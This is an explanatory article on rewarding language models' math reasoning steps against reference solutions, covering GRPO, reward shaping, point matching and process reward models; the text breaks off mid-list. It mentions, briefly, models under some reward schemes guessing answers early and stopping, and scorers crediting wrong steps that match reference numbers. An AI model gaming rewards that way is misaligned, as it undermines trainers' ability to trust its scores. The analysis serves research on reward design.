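# Rewarding reasoning steps that match a reference solution

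## What it means to reward steps against a reference solution

A language model can learn to solve mathematics problems by trial and error. Training software has the model write several solutions to a problem, scores each one, and adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring solutions more likely. The score usually depends only on the final answer. Rewarding steps against a reference solution makes the score also depend on how closely the model's working agrees with a worked solution written by a person or a stronger model. A model that gets only halfway through a problem can then receive some reward. However, many problems can be solved in several ways, and a worked solution shows only one of them.

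A simple example is the school exercise of finding the diagonal of a rectangle with perimeter 20 and area 24. The reference solution starts with the sides, which add up to 10 and multiply to 24. They are therefore the roots of t² − 10t + 24 = 0, which are 4 and 6. By Pythagoras' theorem, the diagonal d satisfies d² = 16 + 36 = 52, so d = 2√13.

An alternative method, meaning a valid solution that differs from the reference solution, can find the diagonal without finding the sides. The squared diagonal is l² + w², which equals (l + w)² − 2lw, so d² = 100 − 48 = 52 and again d = 2√13. This is arguably better mathematics. If the area were 23, the sides would be 5 ± √2, which are awkward to work with, while the alternative method would still take a single subtraction. But it doesn't contain the reference solution's equation in t or the numbers 4 and 6.

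### Learning from scored attempts

An *attempt* is one complete response that the model samples for a problem, including the working and the final answer. An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is correct, and is typically 1 if it is and 0 if it is not. A *process reward* goes to intermediate steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as a sum with one term per step, where each term may depend on the problem and on every step up to that point. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) judges each step by whether it is correct. The definition also allows other tests, such as whether a step agrees with a reference solution.

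Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a common way to turn such scores into learning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt should score. GRPO does without the second network: the trainer samples a group of attempts at one problem and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. If attempt i has reward rᵢ, its *advantage* is

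Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

and the update makes every token of the attempt more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

If two attempts in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The model moves toward the correct attempts and away from the wrong ones. If all eight fail, every difference from the mean is 0 and so is the standard deviation, so the formula gives 0/0. Implementations commonly add a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage exactly 0. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a single attempt at a hard competition problem can run to 30,000 tokens or more. If eight such attempts all fail, they don't move the model in any direction.

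Partial credit, a score between zero and full marks for an attempt that gets part of the way, breaks the tie. Give one of the eight failed attempts a score of 0.5 and leave the others at 0. The mean becomes 0.0625, the standard deviation about 0.165, and the advantages about +2.65 for the one attempt and −0.38 for the other seven. The division has an odd side effect here. A score of 0.05 in place of 0.5 would produce practically the same advantages, because the mean and the standard deviation shrink along with it. When only one attempt in a group earns anything, then, the amount hardly matters, but it matters a great deal which attempt it is. (Some variants of GRPO leave the division out, and with them the amount does count.)

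The usual measure of how often a group of attempts contains a success is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the whole group fails with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 1%, a group of eight contains no success about 92% of the time.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated how often groups would give GRPO no training signal on Big-Math. They used a collection of 215,608 problems, each attempted 64 times by an older model, Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would produce no update, and with groups of 64, 17% still would not. Those figures include problems so easy that every attempt succeeds, which also give GRPO no signal and where partial credit would not help. Llama solved 7.2% of the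 problems on every attempt and 4.0% on none, so this collection has more problems at the easy extreme than at the hard one.

On harder, olympiad-level problems, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, found that more than 80% of groups had no successes at the start of training. Some problems with no measured successes were still solvable. When they sampled again on 334 problems that had produced no success in 128 attempts, 40 yielded at least one correct answer, and the overall rate was about one success per thousand attempts. At that rate, a group of eight attempts would almost never include a success.

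*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between the share of problems on which every attempt was wrong and the model's relative performance. This is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because a weaker model gets every attempt wrong on more problems, whatever made it weaker.

Trainers have alternatives to partial credit. They can discard groups without signal and sample other problems, which saves computation but leaves the hardest problems unlearned. They can also stop subtracting the group average from rewards. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, a 2026 preprint, gives every correct attempt +1 and every wrong one −1, so eight failures still push the model away from what it wrote. The preprint includes a proof that, on average, this push locally raises the chance of at least one success. However, its expected strength depends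 on how much the success probability p responds to a small change in the weights. That response equals p times the average direction that favours successful attempts, so when p is close to zero, the expected push usually is too. Yang and colleagues also object that a penalty lowers the probability of a bad attempt without specifying what the model should write instead.

A third remedy uses the reference solution as a hint. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems with a success rate near zero a "dead zone" and puts the opening of a reference solution into the prompt, so that the model has less left to do. In reference matching, by contrast, the model never sees the reference solution, and only the scoring uses it.

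Even in groups that do produce a signal, outcome reward also has a fault: it applies one advantage to every token of an attempt, in correct and incorrect steps alike. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, had 1,000 solutions by the model Qwen3-8B judged step by step. They found that 18.2% of the steps in attempts with a correct answer were wrong, while 49.9% of the steps in attempts with a wrong answer were right. The labels probably contain some errors, because 18 attempts ended in a wrong answer although every step was judged correct. Even so, updates would discourage many correct steps in failed attempts. Many of these steps come early. In the failed attempts that Yang and colleagues examined, more than 60% of first errors came after the fiftieth step.

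### Valid, helpful, or matching

A process reward needs a test for each step, and three tests are easy to confuse: whether the step is valid, meaning it follows from the problem and the steps before it; whether it helps reach the answer; and whether it matches the reference solution.

In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of how researchers score reasoning, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) distinguish a step's validity from its utility, which is its contribution to a correct answer. They include two interpretations of utility, that the step follows the known solution and that it raises the probability of reaching the answer. When a problem has more than one solution, a step can raise that probability without following the known solution.

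The survey's own illustration, the Game of 24, shows this. A player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 5, 6 and 7, the survey gives the solution 5 + 7 = 12, then 12 − 6 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24. If that is the reference solution, four possible steps fare as follows.

| Step | Valid? | Helps? | Matches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 7 = 12 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 + 5 = 9 | yes | no: 9, 6 and 7 cannot make 24 | no |
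| 6 − 4 = 2, after 5 + 7 = 12 | yes | yes: 12 × 2 = 24 | no |
| 5 + 6 = 12 | no | no | yes, if the test looks only for the number 12 |

Reference matching misses the step 6 − 4 = 2, which is sound and one move from the answer, because the reference solution does not contain it. The step 5 + 6 = 12 is wrong, but a scorer that checks only for the intermediate result 12 would reward it. Outcome reward has the same weakness when it scores a whole attempt by its final answer. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a benchmark of checked solutions, in which as many as 51.8% of the correct-answer solutions to olympiad-level problems contained invalid reasoning.

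A step can also be true and idle. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, make this exact for logic puzzles, where a software solver can check what follows from what. On their definitions:

- A step is *valid* if it is consistent with the clues and the rules of the puzzle and they entail it.
- A step is *tautological* if the rules entail it without any clue.
- A step is *novel* if it is valid, is not tautological, does not restate a clue, and does not already follow from the rules and the steps accepted so far.

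A step that repeats an earlier deduction in other words is therefore valid but gets no reward for novelty. The solver checks each step against the puzzle itself, so this reward needs no reference solution and does not inherently favor one route over another. However, the steps must be in a formal language, and most mathematical writing is not. A deduction can also be new without helping to solve the puzzle.

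### Between copying and checking the answer

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given solutions token by token. It minimizes the sum of −log p(y | x) over pairs of a problem x and a written solution y. In the rectangle example, it would train the model to reproduce the choice of the letter t just as strongly as the quadratic, the sides and the use of the Pythagorean theorem.

*DeepSeekMath* gives a common form for supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, in which each update changes the log-probability of some text, scaled by a weight. Supervised fine-tuning takes the text from the dataset and always uses a weight of 1, while GRPO takes the text from the model and uses the advantage as the weight. Reference matching on the model's own attempts also takes the text from the model, but the reward used to calculate the weight depends on a comparison with the reference solution.

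Training a small model to copy long solutions can make it worse. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 hard problems with worked solutions by a stronger model, DeepSeek R1, and it got worse at competition mathematics. Outcome reward on the same problems brought only marginal gains. They attribute the decline to overfitting to long demonstrations, and the marginal gains to the scarcity of correct attempts. The result comes from one small model and one small dataset, so it is better evidence that there is a gap between the two methods than of how large that gap is.

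A *reference point* is an intermediate result taken from a reference solution that earns the model credit. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, observe that the choice of points determines how much the model has to copy. If every prefix of the reference solution, one ending at each token, counts as a point, the reward approximates imitation of the text. If the final answer is the only point, the reward is an outcome reward. Using a handful of results, which a language model can extract from the written solution, falls between these two cases.

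Matching is much less strict at that setting. Fu and colleagues point out that two different proofs of the same lemma reach the same point, because the later reasoning needs only the lemma. An attempt can therefore differ from the reference in wording, notation and local argument. But an attempt that doesn't need the lemma may skip that point. In the rectangle problem, "the sides are 4 and 6" would be a natural reference point, and the alternative method skips it. Fu and colleagues have a rule for points that an attempt skips on its way to the answer. Whether the rule leaves the best possible model unchanged is a theoretical question.

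Besides theory, the evidence includes training experiments, studies of graders, and reports of training runs that went wrong. Some of the experiments use a process reward model, which is trained to score each step; others measure similarity to reference steps or prompt a language model to act as a *judge* of progress. The grader studies examine what happens when a marking scheme, a list of point-earning items for one problem, is applied to a proof that uses a different method. These sources are not equally informative about alternative methods. Training experiments mostly report how many test problems the finished model solves, and that number can rise even as the model abandons a valid way of solving them. Grader studies provide more direct evidence because they look at single solutions, but a grader's mistake on a proof does not by itself show a change in what a model learns.

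## Theory: when partial credit changes what the best model would do

Extra rewards for intermediate steps can change which behaviour gets the highest total reward. If a scorer rewards a model every time it states that the sides of the rectangle add up to 10, the highest-scoring attempt repeats that statement until it reaches the length limit. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards, encountered this problem long before they trained language models. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of extra reward that avoids it.

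### Rewards that cancel

The theory treats an attempt as a series of states. For a language model, a state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the next piece of text. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, so a language model is a policy. Its *return* is the total reward it receives, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

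Ng, Harada and Russell attach a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state s. On top of the ordinary reward, a move from s to s′ earns

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole attempt with states s₀, s₁, …, sₖ, almost everything cancels. Each potential in between enters once with a plus sign, when the attempt arrives at the state, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. The discounted sum is therefore

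γᵏΦ(sₖ) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) doesn't depend on the policy, and the other term disappears if the process goes on forever, γ is below 1, and Φ is bounded (*Calculus on MDPs*, 2022). All policies then gain or lose the same constant, so the optimal policies stay optimal, however the environment responds to actions. Going around a loop gives no advantage either. Single moves in the loop can earn positive extra reward, but the discounted sum still reduces to the same end terms (*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The same paper restates the converse of the theorem, which is that an extra reward on moves between states must have this form, up to a positive rescaling and shift of the reward, if it has to preserve the optimal policies whatever the environment and original reward.

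Attempts at a mathematics problem end after finitely many steps, so the last potential does not shrink to zero by itself. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee then requires a potential of zero in every final state. Suppose Φ is the number of reference points reached so far and γ is 1. An attempt that reaches four reference points and then gives a wrong answer receives +1 four times and −4 at the end, for a total of 0, the same as an attempt that reaches none.

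Ordinary GRPO gives each attempt one score, and eight failed attempts still have equal scores after pure shaping, so they get no partial credit. Shaping can help a learner that uses the rewards of individual steps, and a good potential can make it learn much faster. But for failed attempts to get different totals, the reward has to break the conditions of the 1999 guarantee, and some other argument has to replace that guarantee.

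### Counting reference points

Fu and colleagues offer such an argument for their method, progressive point matching. They describe the state of an attempt as the set of results it has reached. For a problem with n reference points, the last of which is the final answer, φ(s) is the number of reference points in state s. A segment of text that takes the attempt from sₜ to sₜ₊₁ earns

φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)

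An attempt starts with φ = 0, so its segment rewards add up to φ(sₖ), the number of points it has reached by the end. Repeating a result earns nothing because the set already contains it.

Progressive point matching is potential-based shaping except at the end of a failed attempt. Let r(s) be 1 if the state s contains the final answer and 0 otherwise, and let the potential be Φ(s) = φ(s) − r(s). The segment reward then equals the outcome reward plus Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ). When an attempt fails, pure shaping would subtract the remaining potential at the end, but progressive point matching does not.

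Credit that failed attempts keep can put them ahead of successful ones. Take five reference points for the rectangle problem: l + w = 10, the quadratic t² − 10t + 24 = 0, the sides 4 and 6, d² = 52, and d = 2√13. Consider three attempts:

- Attempt A uses the alternative method correctly. It writes l + w = 10, then d² = 100 − 48 = 52, then d = 2√13.
- Attempt B follows the reference solution as far as d² = 52 and then simplifies √52 to 4√13.
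- Attempt C uses the alternative method but forgets to double the area. It writes l + w = 10, then d² = 100 − 24 = 76.

| Attempt | Answer | Points it states | Plain count | With the shortcut rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: alternative method | right | sum, d², d | 3/5 | 5/5 |
| B: reference method, slip at the end | wrong | sum, quadratic, sides, d² | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| C: alternative method, slip in the middle | wrong | sum | 1/5 | 1/5 |

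Under the plain count, B scores higher than A even though B's answer is wrong. The same fault can affect training. A model that always solves the problem by the alternative method earns 3/5 each time. A model that uses the reference method and gets the last line wrong half the time earns 4.5/5 on average. Training would therefore favour the reference method here, although it halves the success rate.

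Fu and colleagues propose the shortcut rule as a repair. They arrange the reference points in a graph, with an arrow from each prerequisite to the point that depends on it. A point counts as reached if the attempt states it, or if every point that depends on it has been reached. In the rectangle problem the graph is a simple chain, so credit for d² = 52 passes back to the sides, then to the quadratic, then to the sum. Attempt A earns one point for its first line, three when it writes d² = 52, and one for the answer. The rule is stricter where a graph branches. If a lemma supports two cases of a proof, an attempt must finish both cases to get credit for the lemma without stating it.

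Fu and colleagues derive their Proposition 4.1 from the rule. If some policy reaches the final answer with probability 1, then the policies that are optimal under progressive point matching are exactly those that are optimal under outcome reward.

The proof uses the total reward of an attempt, φ(sₖ), which lies between 0 and n. If the attempt reaches the final answer, the total is n, because every reference point leads to the answer and so credit passes back through the whole graph. If it doesn't, the total is at most n − 1, because no reference point depends on the answer and so none can credit it indirectly. The expected total is therefore n only if the policy reaches the answer with probability 1. By assumption some policy does, so the optimal policies are those that always reach the answer. Outcome reward reaches its maximum of 1 under exactly the same condition.

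Adding the outcome reward to a plain count works less well than using the shortcut rule. With a bonus of 1 for a right answer and no shortcut rule, the three attempts would score 1.6, 0.8 and 0.2, so the right answer would score highest. But a correct attempt by the reference method would score 2, so the model could still raise its score by giving up the alternative method. With the shortcut rule, both correct methods score the same. Fu and colleagues usually combine the shortcut rule with the outcome reward.

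### A sound method that fails early

The shortcut rule doesn't help attempt C. It can only pass credit backwards from a reference point, so an alternative method benefits only once it returns to the reference solution. C earns 1/5, for an equation its method happens to share with the reference solution. If C had made its mistake one line later, after d² = 52, it would have earned 4/5 like B. C's idea was good, and forgetting a factor of 2 is hardly worse than B's mistake with a square root.

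Suppose a group of eight attempts contains four like B and four like C. The average score is 0.5, so each B is 0.3 above average and each C is 0.3 below. (Fu and colleagues leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so these differences are the advantages when an attempt gets a single score.) The update makes the reference method more likely and the alternative method less likely, although neither has produced a right answer. If the model then stops trying the alternative method, it may never write an attempt like A, and so never receive the full marks that the shortcut rule would give it.

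Proposition 4.1 doesn't rule this out, because it compares finished policies and doesn't cover how training reaches them. Fu and colleagues argue that their reward lets models learn strategies that differ fundamentally from the reference solution. The proposition supports the claim that the reward allows such strategies, but it gives no reason to expect that a model will find them.

### When the answer is out of reach

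The assumption that some policy always reaches the answer may not hold for the policies that training can choose among, which are only those the model can learn. A model that has to work its way to an answer may not reach it every time, or within its token limit. If every possible policy counts, the assumption is nearly always true, since a policy that happens to know the answer can write it down in a few tokens.

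When no available policy is certain to succeed, the equivalence can fail badly. For example, suppose a model can use either of two methods. The reference method always reaches d² = 52 but never a correct last line, so it earns 4 points out of 5. The alternative method gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise goes wrong as C did, earning 1 point. It therefore averages 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p points, which exceeds 4 only if p is above 3/4. At p = 0.7, a method that never solves the problem earns more on average than one that solves it 70% of the time. Adding an outcome reward worth another 5 points lowers the threshold to 1/3, but the reference method still earns more when p is below that.

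Fu and colleagues distinguish training regimes by token budget. With a very short budget, the model cannot finish, and the best it can do is collect as many reference points as possible. With a long budget, the token limit does not constrain the model, and Proposition 4.1 applies. With an intermediate budget, they found that the model tends to guess an answer early and stop. They place their synthetic tasks in the long-budget regime and their experiments on real mathematics problems in the short and intermediate regimes, so the proposition does not explain the results on real problems.

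Short budgets may still be useful. Collecting reference points may teach a model skills that it can use later with a larger budget, and test results from Fu and colleagues suggest this. Only experiments can settle whether such learning transfers. While the budget is short, however, the reward only counts agreement with the reference solution, so an alternative method that would earn reward only near the end gets none if the budget cuts it off before then.

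The shortcut rule in the software also differs from the one in the proof. A language model builds the graph for each problem, and it is instructed not to let a final answer make specific derivations or case analyses obsolete. The proof needs the final answer to make them obsolete. In the worked example given with the instructions, the marking scheme has ten items, and credit carries back from the tenth to items 2 to 9 but not to item 1. Item 1 only requires stating that an inequality must hold for all positive integers. A correct attempt that omits this statement gets 9/10, as does a wrong attempt that satisfies everything except the final answer. This matters little here, since most attempts will restate the condition. But a graph that follows the instructions more strictly could fail to carry credit back to a real derivation, and a correct alternative method would then lose marks for skipping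 it.

### Paying for steps only when the answer is right

Giving no step credit to attempts with a wrong answer also corrects the ranking of A and B. When applied to the plain count, this *answer-correctness gate* gives A 3/5 and both B and C 0.

Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, use a gate in a method for problems that combine text and images. Their reward is

R = 0.10 × format + 0.25 × right + 0.75 × right × match × (1 + 0.15 × consistent)

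Three of the terms are either 0 or 1: *format* is 1 if software can parse the attempt, *right* is 1 if the final answer is correct, and *consistent* is 1 if the result of the last step equals the reported answer. *Match* is the share of the attempt's own steps whose results agree with results in the reference solution. Matches must follow the order of the reference solution, and each reference result can count only once. Because *right* multiplies the step credit, a wrong attempt cannot score above 0.10 and a correct one cannot score below 0.25.

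Attempt A's score depends on how finely it divides its working. If its three steps end in 10, 52 and 2√13, every step matches and R is about 1.21. If it also gives separate steps to (l + w)² = 100 and 2lw = 48, only three of the five steps match and R drops to about 0.87. The extra steps are correct and make the method easier to follow, but they reduce the reward by more than a quarter. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a valid alternative derivation may receive incomplete credit.

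The gate guarantees that any correct attempt outscores any wrong one, but a model that succeeds less often can still have a higher average score. Suppose one model always solves the rectangle problem by the alternative method, in five steps, and scores 0.87 each time. Another follows the reference solution and succeeds 70% of the time. It scores 1.21 when it succeeds and 0.10 when it fails, so it averages about 0.88, slightly more than the model that is always correct. A model that followed the reference solution and never failed would outscore both. The best possible policy under this reward therefore always answers correctly, but it has to follow the reference solution to get the highest score.

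A gate does more harm on hard problems. If all eight attempts fail, none receives step credit, and StructReward skips the group unless the attempts differ in format. The model then learns nothing from B's four correct results, even though partial credit was meant to provide a signal on problems the model never solves.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) face the same limit with the gate in *SCOPE-RL*. Their step credit comes from a judge rather than a reference solution. The judge labels the steps of correct attempts as useful, mechanical, redundant, reversing or wrong, and an attempt with a wrong answer scores 0. They state that this gives little signal on hard problems until the model can reach correct answers reliably, so they train in two stages. In the first, problems on which fewer than half the attempts succeed come with a list of sub-questions, whose answers the model doesn't see. Half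 of the reward is for the sub-answers and half for the final answer. They use the gated reward only in the second stage.

In the first stage, a sub-answer counts only if all earlier sub-answers are right, and the final answer counts only if all sub-answers are. This is nearly the reverse of the shortcut rule. If the first four reference points of the rectangle problem were the sub-answers, attempt A would earn 1/8 for its correct solution, because it skips the quadratic, while B would earn 1/2. The comparison is a little unfair, since the prompt includes the sub-questions and a model that answers them wouldn't skip the quadratic. But including them also determines which method the model has to use.

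Liu and colleagues compared this order of training with a version that mixed the two rewards from the start. The mixed version averaged 61.0% on four tests, while the sequential version averaged 66.4%. The result fits their explanation that a gate needs a supply of correct attempts. But the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect, because mixing the rewards also changes when in training the model uses sub-questions.

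### How much clearer the signal could be

Fu and colleagues make the theoretical case for partial credit using the signal-to-noise ratio of an update. Each update to the weights is an estimate computed from random attempts. The signal is the average update, and the noise is the standard deviation around that average. The lower the ratio, the harder it is to distinguish the useful direction from the noise.

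Their Theorem 5.1 assumes n points between the start and the answer. The model reaches each point with probability p once that point's prerequisites are in place, independently of the other points. It must reach all n points to get the answer, so an attempt succeeds with probability pⁿ. Under outcome reward, the average update then shrinks roughly like pⁿ and its standard deviation like p^(n/2), so the ratio of the average to the standard deviation shrinks roughly like p^(n/2).

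If each attempt instead receives one score for the share of points it reached, the ratio falls only like 1/√n, under some conditions on the graph. If each segment receives credit for its own points, the ratio is proportional to the mean of C divided by its standard deviation, where C is the number of points an attempt reaches. With p = 0.5, the formulas give the following values.

| Reward | n = 4 | n = 20 |
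|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| One score for the share of points reached | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Credit by segment, points in a chain | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Credit by segment, points unrelated to one another | 2.0 | 4.5 |

The theorem gives these ratios only up to constant factors, so comparisons along a row are more meaningful than comparisons down a column. When the number of points rises from 4 to 20, the ratio for outcome reward falls by a factor of 256. The number of attempts needed for an equally clear update grows with the square of that factor, to about 65,000 times as many. With one score for the share of points, 5 times as many attempts are needed. If the points are unrelated, as in a batch of separate puzzles, and each segment gets its own credit, the signal improves as the task gets longer.

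The independence assumption probably exaggerates the contrast. In real mathematics, a model that understands one step of an argument is more likely to understand the next. In the extreme case where it gets either every step right or every step wrong, an attempt succeeds with probability p however long the problem is, and outcome reward doesn't deteriorate exponentially. Real problems lie somewhere between this case and independence. Outcome signal almost certainly gets rarer as problems get longer, but the theorem is a poor guide to how fast.

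Another assumption matters more for alternative methods. In the theorem's setting, the model always works on the reference points and can succeed only by reaching all of them. The setting contains no attempt like A. A step toward the reference points is therefore also a step toward the answer, and a clearer signal is better. When a problem has several solutions, a step toward the reference points may not be a step toward the answer. The group with four attempts like B and four like C produces a very clear signal, but that signal partly trains the model to abandon a good method.

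### What a step does to the chance of success

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) values a step by how much it changes the chance of success. Let V(s) be the probability that an attempt in state s will end with a correct answer. A step from s to s′ is then worth V(s′) − V(s).

Attempt C shows the advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model solves the rectangle problem 50% of the time from the start, 60% of the time after writing l + w = 10, and 90% of the time after writing d² = (l + w)² − 2lw. The first line is then worth +0.1 and the second +0.3. The slip to d² = 76 lowers the chance of success to about 0, so it is worth about −0.9. C gets credit for its method and a penalty for its arithmetic, roughly as a good teacher would grade it. This is far more informative than a score of 1/5 for the whole attempt.

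These values also telescope. V ends at 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, so the values add up to the outcome reward minus V(s₀), which is the same for every attempt at the problem. With V held fixed, policies therefore rank the same as under outcome reward, and a method has an advantage only if it succeeds more often.

V is hard to find. The direct way is to stop an attempt partway, have a model complete it many times, and count the correct answers, but this takes a lot of compute. If the model never solves the problem, the count is 0 everywhere and the signal disappears, as it does behind a gate. A stronger model could complete the attempts instead, but if it can solve the problem from any starting point, even after an error, the count will be the same after every step and no step will earn credit.

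Fu and colleagues use reference points partly as an easily computed substitute for V. They argue that the success rate from a given state should rise linearly with the number of reference points reached, and they use this relation to choose the instructions for their judge. This is hard to reconcile with the assumptions of their own theorem. If twenty points form a chain and the model reaches each with probability 0.5, its chance of success after j points is 0.5^(20−j). After ten points, that is about one in a thousand. The first point adds about one in a million to the chance of success and the last adds one half, yet each earns the same credit. They check judges with a rank correlation, which cannot distinguish a straight line from this curve because both always increase.

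Equal credit is thus a poor estimate of how much an early step affects the chance of success. But it gives a model that rarely succeeds a usable signal from its early steps, because a reward proportional to their effect on success would be too small to learn from.

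## Experiments that label each step as right or wrong

A grader can label every step of an attempt right or wrong, instead of counting the points it shares with the reference solution. A correct step can earn credit even if the reference solution does not contain it. Labeling steps by hand is slow, so researchers use the labels to train a process reward model, which then labels new attempts. The first labels came from people. Later methods get them by sampling from a model many times, or by having a language model compare the attempt with a reference solution.

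### Labels from people

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with worked solutions. Annotators saw the problem, the reference solution and the model's attempt, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it gave incorrect information or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. Every step before the marked one counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. Only 21 of 91 candidate annotators passed the qualifying test. The final dataset had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 attempts.

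Uesato and colleagues trained a process reward model on these labels to predict whether all the steps so far were correct. For comparison, they trained an outcome reward model, which also scores each step but learns only from final answers. Every step in an attempt gets the same label, based on whether the attempt's final answer was correct. At test time the language model wrote 96 attempts per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

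The process reward model also guided reinforcement learning. For each step of a solution in turn, the language model proposed 96 versions, and the one the reward model scored highest became part of the solution. The language model then trained on the completed solutions.

| Training | Selection | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying worked solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
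| Outcome reward | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Outcome reward | outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Copying worked solutions | outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Copying worked solutions | process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning on step scores | process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning on the outcome model's scores | outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

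Under majority voting, models trained by copying and models trained with outcome reward gave similarly accurate final answers, but those trained with outcome reward used faulty reasoning far more often. Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's predictions agreed with the human step labels more often (85% of the time) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognize a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer, but they warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

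The small differences in the last column mean little. Annotators checked only 200 correct-answer solutions per model, and the 3.8% becomes 0.5% if both annotators must see an error, or 7.1% if just one must. Annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether a correct-answer solution was sound throughout, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34. One solution in the published examples received a bad mark because of a blank line before the answer. *AutoPRM* (2024) later used much the same labelling procedure, also with the standard solution in view, on GSM8K, competition problems and commonsense questions.

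About six months later, OpenAI collected far more labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions. The labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. They marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, for example if it was technically valid but a poor suggestion. They could therefore mark an odd method neutral rather than negative.

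To get more from each label, Lightman and colleagues mainly showed people attempts that reached a wrong answer but that the current reward model rated highly. Each one had to contain a mistake that the reward model had missed. They trained on labels only up to the first error, and scored a complete attempt by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 0.95 give a score of about 0.60. If one of them drops to 0.1, the score falls to about 0.06, so an otherwise good attempt can score poorly because the reward model gives a low probability to one unusual but valid step.

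The process reward model selected a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts per question, it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. But the two reward models had trained on different data. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues used the large process reward model to label the same attempts for several small reward models. Training on step labels still gave better results than training on whole-solution labels at every dataset size, though these labels came from a model, not people.

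These experiments used *best-of-N* selection, in which a reward model picks one of N finished attempts by a language model. The language model never trained on the scores. If the reward model underrated an alternative method, attempts using it would be picked less often, but the language model would keep producing them. In reinforcement learning, the same mistake could do much more harm, because the language model trains on the scores and could learn to avoid the method.

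### Labels from sampled continuations

Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, labels steps without human annotators. It estimates a step's quality from the correctness of sampled continuations, as *LeanPRM* (2026) summarizes. This is the direct way to estimate V, the chance of success from a given state.

Suppose an attempt at the rectangle problem has reached

d² = (l + w)² − 2lw

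and three of eight continuations end with 2√13. The estimated chance of success is 3/8, or 0.375. A trainer can use that number as the label, or call the step correct because at least one continuation succeeded. The five failures may all come from later arithmetic, and nothing in the procedure checks the equation itself.

An invalid step can get the same label. Suppose another attempt has reached d² = (l + w)² − lw = 76, and three of the eight continuations correct the missing factor of 2. The estimate is again 3/8. A valid step gets 0 out of 8 if it belongs to a method that the model cannot finish. The estimate therefore depends on what this model can finish and doesn't measure whether the step follows from what came before.

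Eight samples also give a noisy estimate. If each continuation from a step has a 10% chance of success, all eight fail about 43% of the time. The rule that one success is enough then labels the step "wrong" nearly as often as "right". More samples reduce this noise, but the chance of success still doesn't show whether the step is valid.

Process reward models also take a lot of work to build. Yang and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen team needed roughly three million sampled attempts and complex filtering to build its Qwen2.5-Math-PRM series. They cite the team's 2025 paper, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, as one of their sources for the claim that training with such models is unstable.

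Sampled continuations have a clear advantage for judging alternative methods because they use only the final answer from the reference solution. But the labels favour methods that the sampling model already uses well, so an elegant method that it rarely completes will look worse than a clumsy one that it completes reliably.

### Aligning steps with the reference solution

Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2025), in *SPARE*, use the worked solution for more than its last line. Their method has a language model read the problem, the reference solution and the attempt, and label every step in a single response. For each step, the model does the following:

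1. It identifies the related material, which can be sentences in the problem, steps in the reference solution, or other steps in the attempt. The prompt suggests looking for similar meaning, numbers, variables and structure.
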